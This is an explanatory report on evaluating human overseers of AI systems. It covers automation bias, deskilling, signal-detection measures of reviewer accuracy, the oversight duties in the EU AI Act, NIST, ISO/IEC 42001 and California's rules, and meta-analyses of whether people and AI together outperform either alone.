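# Evaluating human-AI teams and keeping human overseers competent

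## What is being judged when a person oversees an AI system?

Human oversight of an AI system means assigning one or more people to watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. For example, radiologists check scans that software has already read, pilots supervise an autopilot, and software engineers review changes that an automated tool has already examined. Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require oversight for high-risk uses. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity, which means that an organisation has to assign the role, train the person who holds it and give that person a place in its structure. In the paper, oversight is effective if it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe, so having a reviewer present is not enough.

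A human-AI workflow is a process in which an AI system and one or more people contribute to the same output or decision. The overseer (called the "operator" in older writing on industrial plants) is the person whose job is to monitor the system, check its output, overrule it or take over from it. A human control is a step in the workflow where a person must catch or prevent a specified kind of error.

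### What overseers do

Oversight covers at least four jobs. Some overseers approve each output before it takes effect, like a radiologist who corrects an AI-drafted report on a patient. Others monitor a system while it runs and act only if something looks wrong. Auditors review past cases, as when a senior radiologist rechecks old diagnoses or a clinical safety officer looks for drift, a change in the system's accuracy over time. Other overseers take over when the system fails, as a pilot does when the autopilot disconnects.

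Gaube and colleagues sort the same activities into layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, systemic oversight looks at many cases together and may lead to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. One person can fill several roles. For example, a radiologist can use a diagnostic tool, override it on one scan, and report a pattern of bad outputs to the people who maintain it. Sharing a role between people carries a risk. Gaube and colleagues documented a hiring process with two designated overseers and found that each might leave the responsibility to the other.

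Testing someone in one oversight job gives little evidence of how well they would do another, because the conditions differ. The approver can see the output but often has little time. The auditor has time, but the harm may already have happened. The person who takes over may have neither time nor recent practice. An overseer who spots an error also needs the authority, the skill and a workable way to act on it.

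### Four questions behind one figure

Organisations often report a single number for the whole human-AI team, such as the share of final decisions that were right. That number can be the same whether or not the reviewer catches the system's errors. Suppose an AI system classifies 1,000 cases and gets 20 wrong. If one reviewer approves every output without reading it, the final decisions are 98 percent accurate. If another reads every case, corrects 15 of the 20 errors and mistakenly overturns 15 of the 980 correct outputs, the final decisions are also 98 percent accurate.

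Whether a human and an AI system produce good output together is a separate question from whether the human reviewer catches errors. An organisation needs to answer the first to decide if the workflow is worth having, and the second to decide if it can count the reviewer as a safeguard.

The third thing being judged is the experience of the people involved. Overseers know whether they have time to read what they sign, and people affected by a decision may know of harm that no test case covers. Complaints about the job can also be informative. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Bainbridge described the monitoring job as very boring but very responsible, with no chance to acquire or keep the qualities that the responsibility requires.

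The last thing to judge is whether the overseer could still do the work without the AI, or at least recognise the errors that matter. This is called unaided competence, and good results with the AI running do not establish it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) simulates organisations whose staff check work with the help of an automated checker. With the most informative checker, staff and checker together detected 99.3 percent of errors. The cheapest policy for that organisation was to keep no routine practice, and when the checker first failed, its staff detected only 21.5 percent. With the least informative checker, detection was 86.8 percent with the checker working and 75.0 percent when it first failed. These results come from a model with chosen parameters, not from measurements in a workplace, and in the model retraining closes most of the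 gap within ten periods. They are still enough to show that a high joint score does not prove that staff can detect errors well without the checker.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge's paper on why a fallback would weaken is still the usual starting point for the topic. She wrote about process industries, with some examples from flight decks. She observed that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to check that the automatic system is working, and take over or call someone more experienced when it is not.

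Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. A former expert who has spent a long time monitoring may now behave like the novice. He will also find it hard to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from his own handling. Something has usually gone wrong when he has to take over, so he needs more skill than he did in normal running.

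Taking over also requires two kinds of knowledge. The first is a long-term understanding of how the process behaves, which people build through use and feedback and find harder to recall the less they use it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The second is knowledge of what the process is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this knowledge, but someone who must act at once has no time to do so.

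Bainbridge argued that monitoring is harder than it looks. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can replace this visual watch, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Having operators keep a written log does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if the computer was installed because it makes decisions faster and uses more factors than a person can, the person cannot check in real time that its decisions are correct. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, where operators rarely intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

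Much of this argument rests on what psychologists knew about memory and attention, rather than on measurements of operators before and after automation. Researchers have since looked for loss of skill directly, in groups such as airline pilots and doctors. The argument also fits present-day AI imperfectly. A lawyer can take an hour to review a drafted contract, which is longer than a reactor operator has to respond. But Bainbridge also advised that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow. That advice is hard to apply to many current AI systems because they are so opaque.

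Later research on automation has mostly made her point more precise. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists her ironies beside a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results when everything works but increases dependence and can make performance worse when something fails. It also describes a conundrum in which the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to and be able to take over.

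The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article of July 2026, applies the argument to AI and proposes that organisations ask whether the person in the loop could still do the job alone. That test may be stricter than necessary. Gan and Gan point out that an organisation can preserve the ability to detect a specified error without preserving every task through which people learned it, because exercises and simulations may replace routine work. If the organisation can safely suspend the service or use a second, independent check, it may need to keep little human skill in reserve. Where it does need that skill, they add, good intentions may not be enough to preserve it. The managers in their model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because practice costs money.

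### Three ways for an overseer to fail

An overseer can miss an error or mishandle a takeover for reasons that have nothing to do with lost skill.

An overseer can lose track of the situation, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. People who work with automation have a poor grasp of what is going on, and so perform badly when they have to act. The National Academies attribute this to lapses in monitoring, misplaced trust, systems that give poor feedback, and the lower engagement of people who have handed over most of the task. Simulator training does not show operators the current state of a plant. They need information and time, which can come from alarms, displays that show the current state against the target, and a briefing before the handover.

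Automation bias is a different failure, in which a person follows an automated system's wrong advice or misses a problem because the system did not flag it. A radiologist with good eyesight and training may still miss bleeding on a scan because the software marked none. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found the bias in novices and experts, in individuals and in teams, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The studies it reviewed predate current AI, so that conclusion may not hold for every current form of training. The review also found that complacency, a closely related lapse in checking, arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. An employer should therefore look at the overseer's workload and how the system presents its advice before paying for more training.

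The failure that Bainbridge's argument predicts is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. The remedy is to practice the work without the AI and get feedback. People who learned the job using the AI may never have had the skill, in which case they need initial training rather than a refresher.

Gan and Gan note that a score taken while the AI is assisting cannot be used to determine whether someone is performing well today but learning less. Comparing performance under different conditions can help identify the cause of a failure. If the radiologist who missed the unmarked bleeding finds it on similar scans with the software switched off, she has the skill and more likely deferred to the software. If she misses it there too, she needs practice or training. A control-room operator who fails in the first minute of a sudden takeover, but handles the same fault after a proper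 briefing, had lost track of the process. These causes can occur together, and a tired reviewer with faded skills has more reason to rely on the AI.

### Hits, false alarms and d'

All such comparisons need a measure of how well a reviewer tells errors from sound work. The hit rate is the share of errors that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the reviewer flags.

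Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate is useful alone. A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate. In the batch of 1,000 cases with 20 errors, that reviewer would raise 1,000 flags, of which 20, or 2 percent, would be right. That is the same as the system's error rate, so the flags don't help locate the errors, and someone still has to check all 1,000 cases. A reviewer with an 80 percent hit rate and a 10 percent false-alarm rate would raise 114 flags, of which 16, or 14 percent, would be right. This reviewer would miss four errors but leave only 114 cases to check.

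Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, combines the two rates. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. The idea is that every case leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Errors arouse more suspicion on average than sound cases do, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer flags whatever exceeds some threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formula for the sensitivity index, written d' and read "d prime":

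d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard normal curve that has that proportion of the curve's area to its left. The standard normal curve is the bell-shaped curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half of its area lies to the left of the centre, so z(50 percent) is 0. Similarly, z(80 percent) is 0.84 and z(10 percent) is −1.28, so the reviewer with 80 percent hits and 10 percent false alarms has a d' of 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.12. Each z value gives the threshold's position relative to one group of cases. Subtracting one from the other cancels the threshold and leaves the distance between the average error and the average sound case, in standard deviations.

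| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 80% | 10% | 2.12 |
| Flags only when fairly sure | 60% | 3% | 2.13 |
| Flags at slight doubt | 95% | 32% | 2.11 |
| Flags half of all cases at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The top three reviewers are about equally good at telling errors from sound work, but they differ in how readily they object. Which of them an employer should prefer depends on how serious a missed error is compared with a needless second look, which d' does not measure.

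The d' values of zero for rejecting or approving everything are a convention, because z is infinite at 0 and 100 percent. If only one of the two rates is 0 or 100 percent, d' is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of error cases and of sound cases. With this correction, someone who catches 20 errors out of 20 and wrongly flags 10 sound cases out of 100 gets a d' of about 3.2.

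The index also assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for errors and for sound cases. If this is false, d' shifts with the threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the equal spread is doubtful for some tasks and cannot be tested with yes-or-no judgements alone. To test it, reviewers would have to rate how sure they are.

Separating ability from threshold matters in practice. Quality-control inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this is usually because they become more reluctant to flag items, not because they become worse at spotting faults. Encouraging them to flag more readily can then restore the hit rate. If their ability (d') had fallen, the same encouragement would restore the hit rate only by producing more false alarms than at the start of the shift.

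## What do laws and standards require of overseers and their employers?

An employer can use a hit rate and a false-alarm rate to define an overseer's competence. For example, a benefits office could require anyone who reviews an AI system's fraud alerts to catch 80 percent of the wrong alerts in a test set, object to no more than 10 percent of the sound ones, and retake the test every six months. The main laws and standards on human oversight require competent overseers, but they mostly leave the choice of test, threshold and interval to the employer.

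### The EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and attaches its oversight duties to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or deciding who gets public benefits. Others are high-risk because they belong to a product, such as a medical device, that already falls under an EU safety law listed in Annex I. The Act divides the duties between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it in their work. A company that sells scan-reading software is a provider, and the hospital that runs the software is a deployer.

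Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, applies to providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
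- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

The article does not define "effectively". It sets a minimum number of overseers only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer of such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

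The AI Act's reference to automation bias is unusual, because laws rarely name a psychological tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the duty to help overseers stay aware of the bias falls on the provider, although the bias also depends on how and where people use the system. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it cannot control how many scans an hour the hospital gives each radiologist. The duty is also hard to enforce, since a regulator would have to establish what an overseer was aware of. Even awareness may not be enough, given Parasuraman and Manzey's doubts that training can prevent the bias.

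Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The article otherwise leaves them free to organise their own staff and resources. It does not define "necessary", and unlike Article 14 it does not mention automation bias. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These logs could help an auditor reconstruct what the system did, but they may contain nothing about how carefully the overseer read its outputs.

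Article 4 is broader and weaker. It covers AI systems in general, including those that are not high-risk, and has applied since February 2025. It concerns "AI literacy", which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Until July 2026, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now requires them to take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows an added provision that organisations need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. The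 legislators justified the change by saying that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened smaller companies.

The old wording did not require testing either. Before the change, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, explained that Article 4 did not require anyone to measure what employees know about AI. The amendment still matters because it removed the word "sufficient", which a regulator could have used to argue that a particular workforce's literacy fell short. By contrast, a policy brief from interface, a European think tank, proposes three tiers of AI literacy, based on how much a worker deals with AI and how consequential those dealings are, with a way of measuring each tier. Even measured literacy would not establish that someone can do a particular oversight job. A recruiter may understand how a screening system works and still fail to notice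 that it has rejected a good candidate.

### When the EU duties apply

The Digital Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products covered by Annex I. The European Union said it postponed the duties because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready on time.

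Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a system is already on the market or in use on the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system in 2027 could therefore keep using it without meeting Article 26's requirements on overseers, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design has changed. The Commission can also limit how Article 14 applies to AI in products where existing product law gives at least equal protection, and it must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way.

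The guidance on Articles 14 and 26 is also incomplete. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk systems (2026) help an organisation work out whether its system is high-risk, but leave the resulting duties to later guidelines. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to issue guidelines on both articles but sets no publication date for them, although it does for some other guidelines.

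European standards may eventually supply more detail. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows an officially recognised "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards should refer to the state of research on automation bias, and that both providers and deployers should be accountable for addressing that bias. Such a standard could require a provider to test whether typical users notice the system's errors, which Article 14 does not expressly require.

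### NIST and ISO

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. The framework is voluntary. It lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve, grouped under four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and gives each outcome a number. Five of these "subcategories" bear directly on oversight:

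- GOVERN 3.2: policies define and differentiate people's roles and responsibilities in working with AI and overseeing it.
- MAP 3.4: the organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for making operators and practitioners proficient with the system's performance and trustworthiness.
- MAP 3.5: the organisation does the same for its human oversight processes.
- MEASURE 1.2: the organisation regularly assesses whether its metrics are appropriate and its existing controls effective.
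- MEASURE 3.3: users and affected communities can report problems and appeal outcomes, and their feedback enters the evaluation of the system.

MAP 3.4 comes closest to requiring a test of the overseer, but it is about assessing processes. A company could assess its training course by checking that everyone attended and liked it, without finding out whether anyone can spot a wrong output. MEASURE 1.2 may be more demanding in practice. A company that counts its reviewers as a control should regularly assess whether they are effective, and the hit rate is an obvious measure. NIST does not specify how often to do this or what hit rate would be good enough. Its companion *Playbook* of optional suggestions includes developing certification procedures for people who operate AI systems, but it sets no pass mark either.

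ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard also published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation controls its development or use of AI. Unlike NIST's framework, it is written so that an outside auditor can certify an organisation against it. Clause 7.2 requires the organisation to determine what competence its staff need, ensure that they have it through education, training or experience, evaluate whether any training it gave was effective, and keep records as evidence. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals.

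An auditor can therefore ask a hospital for evidence that the radiologists who oversee its software are competent, but the hospital can largely choose what evidence to provide. It might provide medical qualifications and years of service, which are relevant but are weak evidence of whether the radiologists overrule this software when it is wrong. Under the standard, it could instead provide their results on a set of scans with known errors. Certification covers the management system, so a certificate does not establish that any particular overseer passed such a test.

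### Meaningful human involvement in California

Data-protection law often gives people extra rights when a machine makes an important decision about them, so it has to define when a human has really taken part. The California Privacy Protection Agency does so in its regulations on automated decision-making technology, which took effect in January 2026. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and healthcare, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

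The regulations set three conditions for human involvement. The person must know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision. They must review and analyse the output along with any other relevant information. They must also have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A manager who approves an AI system's list of rejected applicants without opening the applications does not meet the second condition, even if she has the authority to change the list. The business must then treat the decision as automated, and its duties include notifying applicants and, subject to exceptions, letting them opt out.

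This definition is more concrete than "necessary competence". It excludes a reviewer who only clicks to approve, and an investigator could check parts of it, such as how long files stayed open. But it does not require anyone to show that the reviewer catches errors. A manager could read every application, understand the scores and have full authority, yet still agree with the system every time it is wrong. The rule also gives businesses a reason to put a person into the process, because adequate human involvement exempts the decision from the rules on automated decisions.

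### Tests, intervals and thresholds

The table compares the texts on whether they specify how to test an overseer's competence, how often, and what result is good enough.

| Text | What it requires | Test | Interval | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that enables effective oversight | None specified | None | None |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | None specified | None | "Necessary", undefined |
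| AI Act, Article 4 | Measures to support AI literacy | None specified | None | No specific level required |
| NIST framework | Assessed processes for proficiency and oversight, and regular assessment of controls | Organisation chooses | "Regularly", undefined | Organisation chooses |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Competent staff, evaluated training, records and audits | Organisation chooses | Organisation plans its own audits | Organisation chooses |
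| California regulations | Ability to interpret the output, actual review, and authority to change the decision | None specified | None | None |

Gan and Gan also criticize the AI Act for not specifying how overseers stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone verifies that they could manage while an automated component is unavailable. An overseer might meet the requirements of Article 26 when appointed but not three years later, and the article sets no date for the employer to check.

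This vagueness can reasonably be defended, because the AI Act covers recruiters, border guards and radiologists, and no single test or pass mark would suit all of them. An 80 percent hit rate might be adequate for spotting badly worded letters but far too low for spotting bleeding in the brain. Rules on recent practice for airline pilots and reactor operators can be exact because each set covers one well-understood job. Open terms such as "necessary" also let regulators and courts expect more as knowledge improves.

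This defence explains why a general law doesn't set the number, but not why it leaves out any duty to choose one. A legislature could require each deployer to name the errors its overseers must catch, set its own threshold and interval, and keep the results for inspection. ISO/IEC 42001 already comes fairly close to this for organisations that adopt it, and the Commission could recommend something similar in its guidelines on Article 26.

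### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues that better wording would not solve the problem. His 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some required that officials be free to overrule an algorithm, and some required human input to be "meaningful". Green found that all three approaches assume abilities that people mostly lack. He concluded from research on automation bias, and on how judges and other officials use risk scores, that people are poor at judging the quality of an algorithm's output. They often accept wrong advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

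His other objection is that human oversight can make an unreliable or controversial system seem legitimate. The agency can point to the person who checks the system, and the public may then accept a system it would otherwise have rejected. When the system causes harm, the official who approved the output can take the blame, even though the agency chose the system and the vendor built it. An ineffective human check can therefore be worse than no check, because the agency might not have adopted the system without it.

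Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight." Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that people can carry out any oversight it plans. It could go ahead only after the public reviewed and approved the justification through a democratic process. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that criticizes the Act, calls this approach promising.

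Much of this persuades me less as a claim about all oversight than as a claim about where the burden of proof should lie.

 

Green's survey covers government algorithms, and his evidence on human ability comes from particular tasks and tools. A radiologist with enough time may still be able to catch a specific kind of error, but Green's evidence makes it unsafe for an agency to assume this without testing it.

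### The conditions for effective oversight

Gaube and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They cite Green for the point that some oversight may not be humanly possible, and warn that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Their answer is to specify what has to be in place before oversight can work. They list three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervention, which the benefits office can illustrate:

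- **Information availability:** the official can see the evidence that would reveal a wrong fraud alert, such as the claimant's latest payslip, before the payment stops.
- **Information detection:** she notices it, because the screen does not bury it and she has time to look.
- **Information interpretation:** she understands that the payslip contradicts the alert, and how serious a wrongly stopped payment would be.
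- **Oversight capability:** she has the authority, skill and willingness to overrule the alert, and knows whether that is her job or a colleague's.
- **Intervention feasibility:** overruling the alert is possible in practice and actually addresses the harm. If it takes an hour of paperwork and she has 60 alerts a day, it is not feasible.

These conditions are more useful to an employer than a general demand for competence, because each one can be checked and fixed in a different way. Training will not help an official whose screen doesn't show the payslip. A quota that rewards quick approval can prevent effective oversight even when the official meets every other condition, and the paper lists such productivity targets among the things that undermine oversight.

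The paper also distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, they identify inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, they overrule the system when it is wrong and trust it when it works well, and do this well enough that the two together do better than either alone. An employer needs to choose between these aims before it can choose a suitable test.

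Gaube and colleagues provide a template for putting the conditions into practice. An organisation describes the task and the AI system, then the people, tools and rules for overseeing it, and finally how overseers monitor the system, assess risk, decide and intervene. In their radiology example, if the errors that radiologists correct form a pattern, the clinical lead can suspend the software for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor. The radiologist therefore does not have to be the only safeguard, which partly answers Green's doubts about what one person can do.

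The evidence for the template is still limited. The researchers applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, and found that it clarified responsibilities and exposed gaps, but they did not measure whether overseers caught more errors afterwards. They also acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several AI models or agents interact.

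Their framework answers Green's objection about ability better than his objection about legitimacy. It replaces the assumption that people can oversee AI with conditions an organisation can check. But an agency could complete the template for a system it should not be using, and the paperwork might make the system look more acceptable. Gaube and colleagues list the limits and legitimacy of oversight among the challenges still open. Green's proposal would partly address them by making adoption depend on the evidence. The benefits office would have to test its officials on alerts with known answers, under their normal workload, and publish the results before the system stopped anyone's payments.

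## Do people and AI together do better than either alone?

An agency that plans to pair its officials with an AI system could instead leave the work to the officials alone or to the system alone. To find out which arrangement is best, the agency has to compare all three on the same cases, with the same measure of quality. This is called a three-arm comparison.

### Augmentation and synergy

Augmentation means that people with AI do better than people alone. Synergy, the most demanding of Gaube and colleagues' three aims for oversight, also requires them to do better than the AI alone. The amounts are:

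augmentation = people with AI − people alone

synergy = people with AI − the better of people alone and AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that gave people an AI's predictions on several tasks. The AI was equally accurate on the two tasks below, but the results were very different.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Augmentation | Synergy |
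|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

A travel website that cared only about accuracy would do better to let the AI check the hotel reviews by itself. Without the AI-alone arm, the hotel reviews would look like the greater success, because the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points on them, compared with 9 on the other task.

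Leaving out the AI-alone arm can also hide a missed opportunity. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written diagnostic cases and let half of them use GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points (95 percent confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median of 92 percent, so the physicians using it were not getting the benefit of what it could do. A hospital that saw only the two physician arms might conclude that the model had little to offer. The 92 percent figure comes from a secondary analysis, and because the cases were already written up, it does not show that the model can examine a patient.

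Augmentation, rather than synergy, is the relevant measure when the law requires a person to make the decision or the AI is unsafe to leave alone, because the employer then has to choose between people with AI and people without it. Testing the AI alone is still worthwhile, because it shows how much the human decision raises or lowers accuracy.

### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results, or "effect sizes", from 106 experiments that had all three arms and were published between January 2020 and June 2023. To put accuracy, error and quality scores on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

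On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), a gain called augmentation. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 percent of people working alone. But people with AI did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, so there was no synergy on average.

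| People with AI, compared with the better party alone | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks (choosing among fixed options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks (producing open-ended content) | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People were stronger than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| The AI was stronger than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

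The gain on creation tasks is uncertain because it rests on only 34 effect sizes, although the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant. The difference between tasks where people alone outperform the AI and tasks where the AI alone outperforms people is larger and better supported. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to follow the AI. If they are right, a hospital could have synergy with one version of its software and lose it with a more accurate version, even if the radiologists' own results improved.

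These averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace, because almost all of the variation between results (97.7 percent) reflected real differences between experiments and conditions rather than chance in who took part. The average gain over people alone may also be overestimated, because the researchers found signs that journals favour studies where AI helps people.

The experiments also mostly tested older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In October 2026 their collection had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers and showed a similar pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because fewer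 than one in ten included a test of the AI alone. It falls to 0.20 when eight outlying experiments are excluded.

This update is also provisional because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They included only peer-reviewed work, so the experiments probably don't cover the newest models.

Both reviews suggest that how people and AI share the work matters. The older review included only three experiments that gave them separate parts of the task, too few for a clear result. In the newer review, synergy was greater in experiments that divided the work, but that analysis was exploratory, and those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

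### Outcome feedback

Most of the older experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. In the typical study, participants judged 30 cases in a single session, had no practice, and were not told the correct answer after judging a case. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave this outcome feedback.

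Feedback could help people learn when to rely on an AI. Suppose an AI identifies sparrows well and gulls badly. People who are told the correct answers can notice, after several gulls, that they should rely on the AI less for gulls, while people who aren't told can judge it only by their own opinion. An explanation that shows which features the AI used, such as the colour of the beak, could speed up this learning. But without feedback, an explanation may just make a wrong answer more convincing.

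The results loosely fit this account. The table gives synergy as Hedges' g, with 95 percent credible intervals. If the statistical model is right, each interval has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value.

| Studies | Without feedback | With feedback | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to +0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to +0.48) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

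(The model estimates each difference directly, so it does not exactly equal one column minus the other.)

Explanations were associated with a clear loss when people got no feedback, and tended towards a gain when they did, though the interval for that gain includes zero. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

This evidence is all correlational, because none of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The studies with feedback may have had better results for another reason, such as an easier task. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 effect sizes. One study, on product reviews and law-school admission questions, supplied at least 36 of the 98 effect sizes that involved any feedback. All the experiments took place in laboratories or online, and nearly all the feedback came after every case.

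Few jobs provide feedback like that. A recruiter never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, and a radiologist may learn only months later whether a patient had cancer. Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback hinders learning. An employer could partly make up for this by having reviewers judge some adjudicated cases every week, meaning cases where independent experts have settled the correct answer, and then showing them where they and the AI went wrong. Since the benefit is unproven, the employer could give this feedback to a random half of its reviewers first and compare the two groups.

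### Newer experiments with language models

The clearest recent case of synergy is in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 69 volunteers in a classroom played a game in which they repeatedly ordered stock for a shop. A traditional algorithm recommended how much to order, and a language model could accept or change that recommendation. The score is profit as a share of what a shop would earn if it met all demand and never had leftover stock.

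| Who made the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| Traditional algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Person advised by the algorithm | 0.466 |
| Language model advised by the algorithm | 0.482 |
| Person advised by both | 0.534 |
| Language model, with a person giving guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

People advised by both a traditional algorithm and a language model scored about 10 percent higher than the better of the human alone and the AI alone. People in the "human alone" arm still had the traditional algorithm's advice, so nobody played unaided. That is a fair baseline for a company that already uses such an algorithm and is deciding whether to add a language model, but it does not show how people would do without any software.

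Players who placed every order did significantly better than those who only gave occasional guidance, and the guidance did not raise the average above that of the language model working without a person. Players who placed the orders could correct particular mistakes. For example, when shipments never arrived, the model sometimes kept counting them as stock on the way, and players noticed and ordered more.

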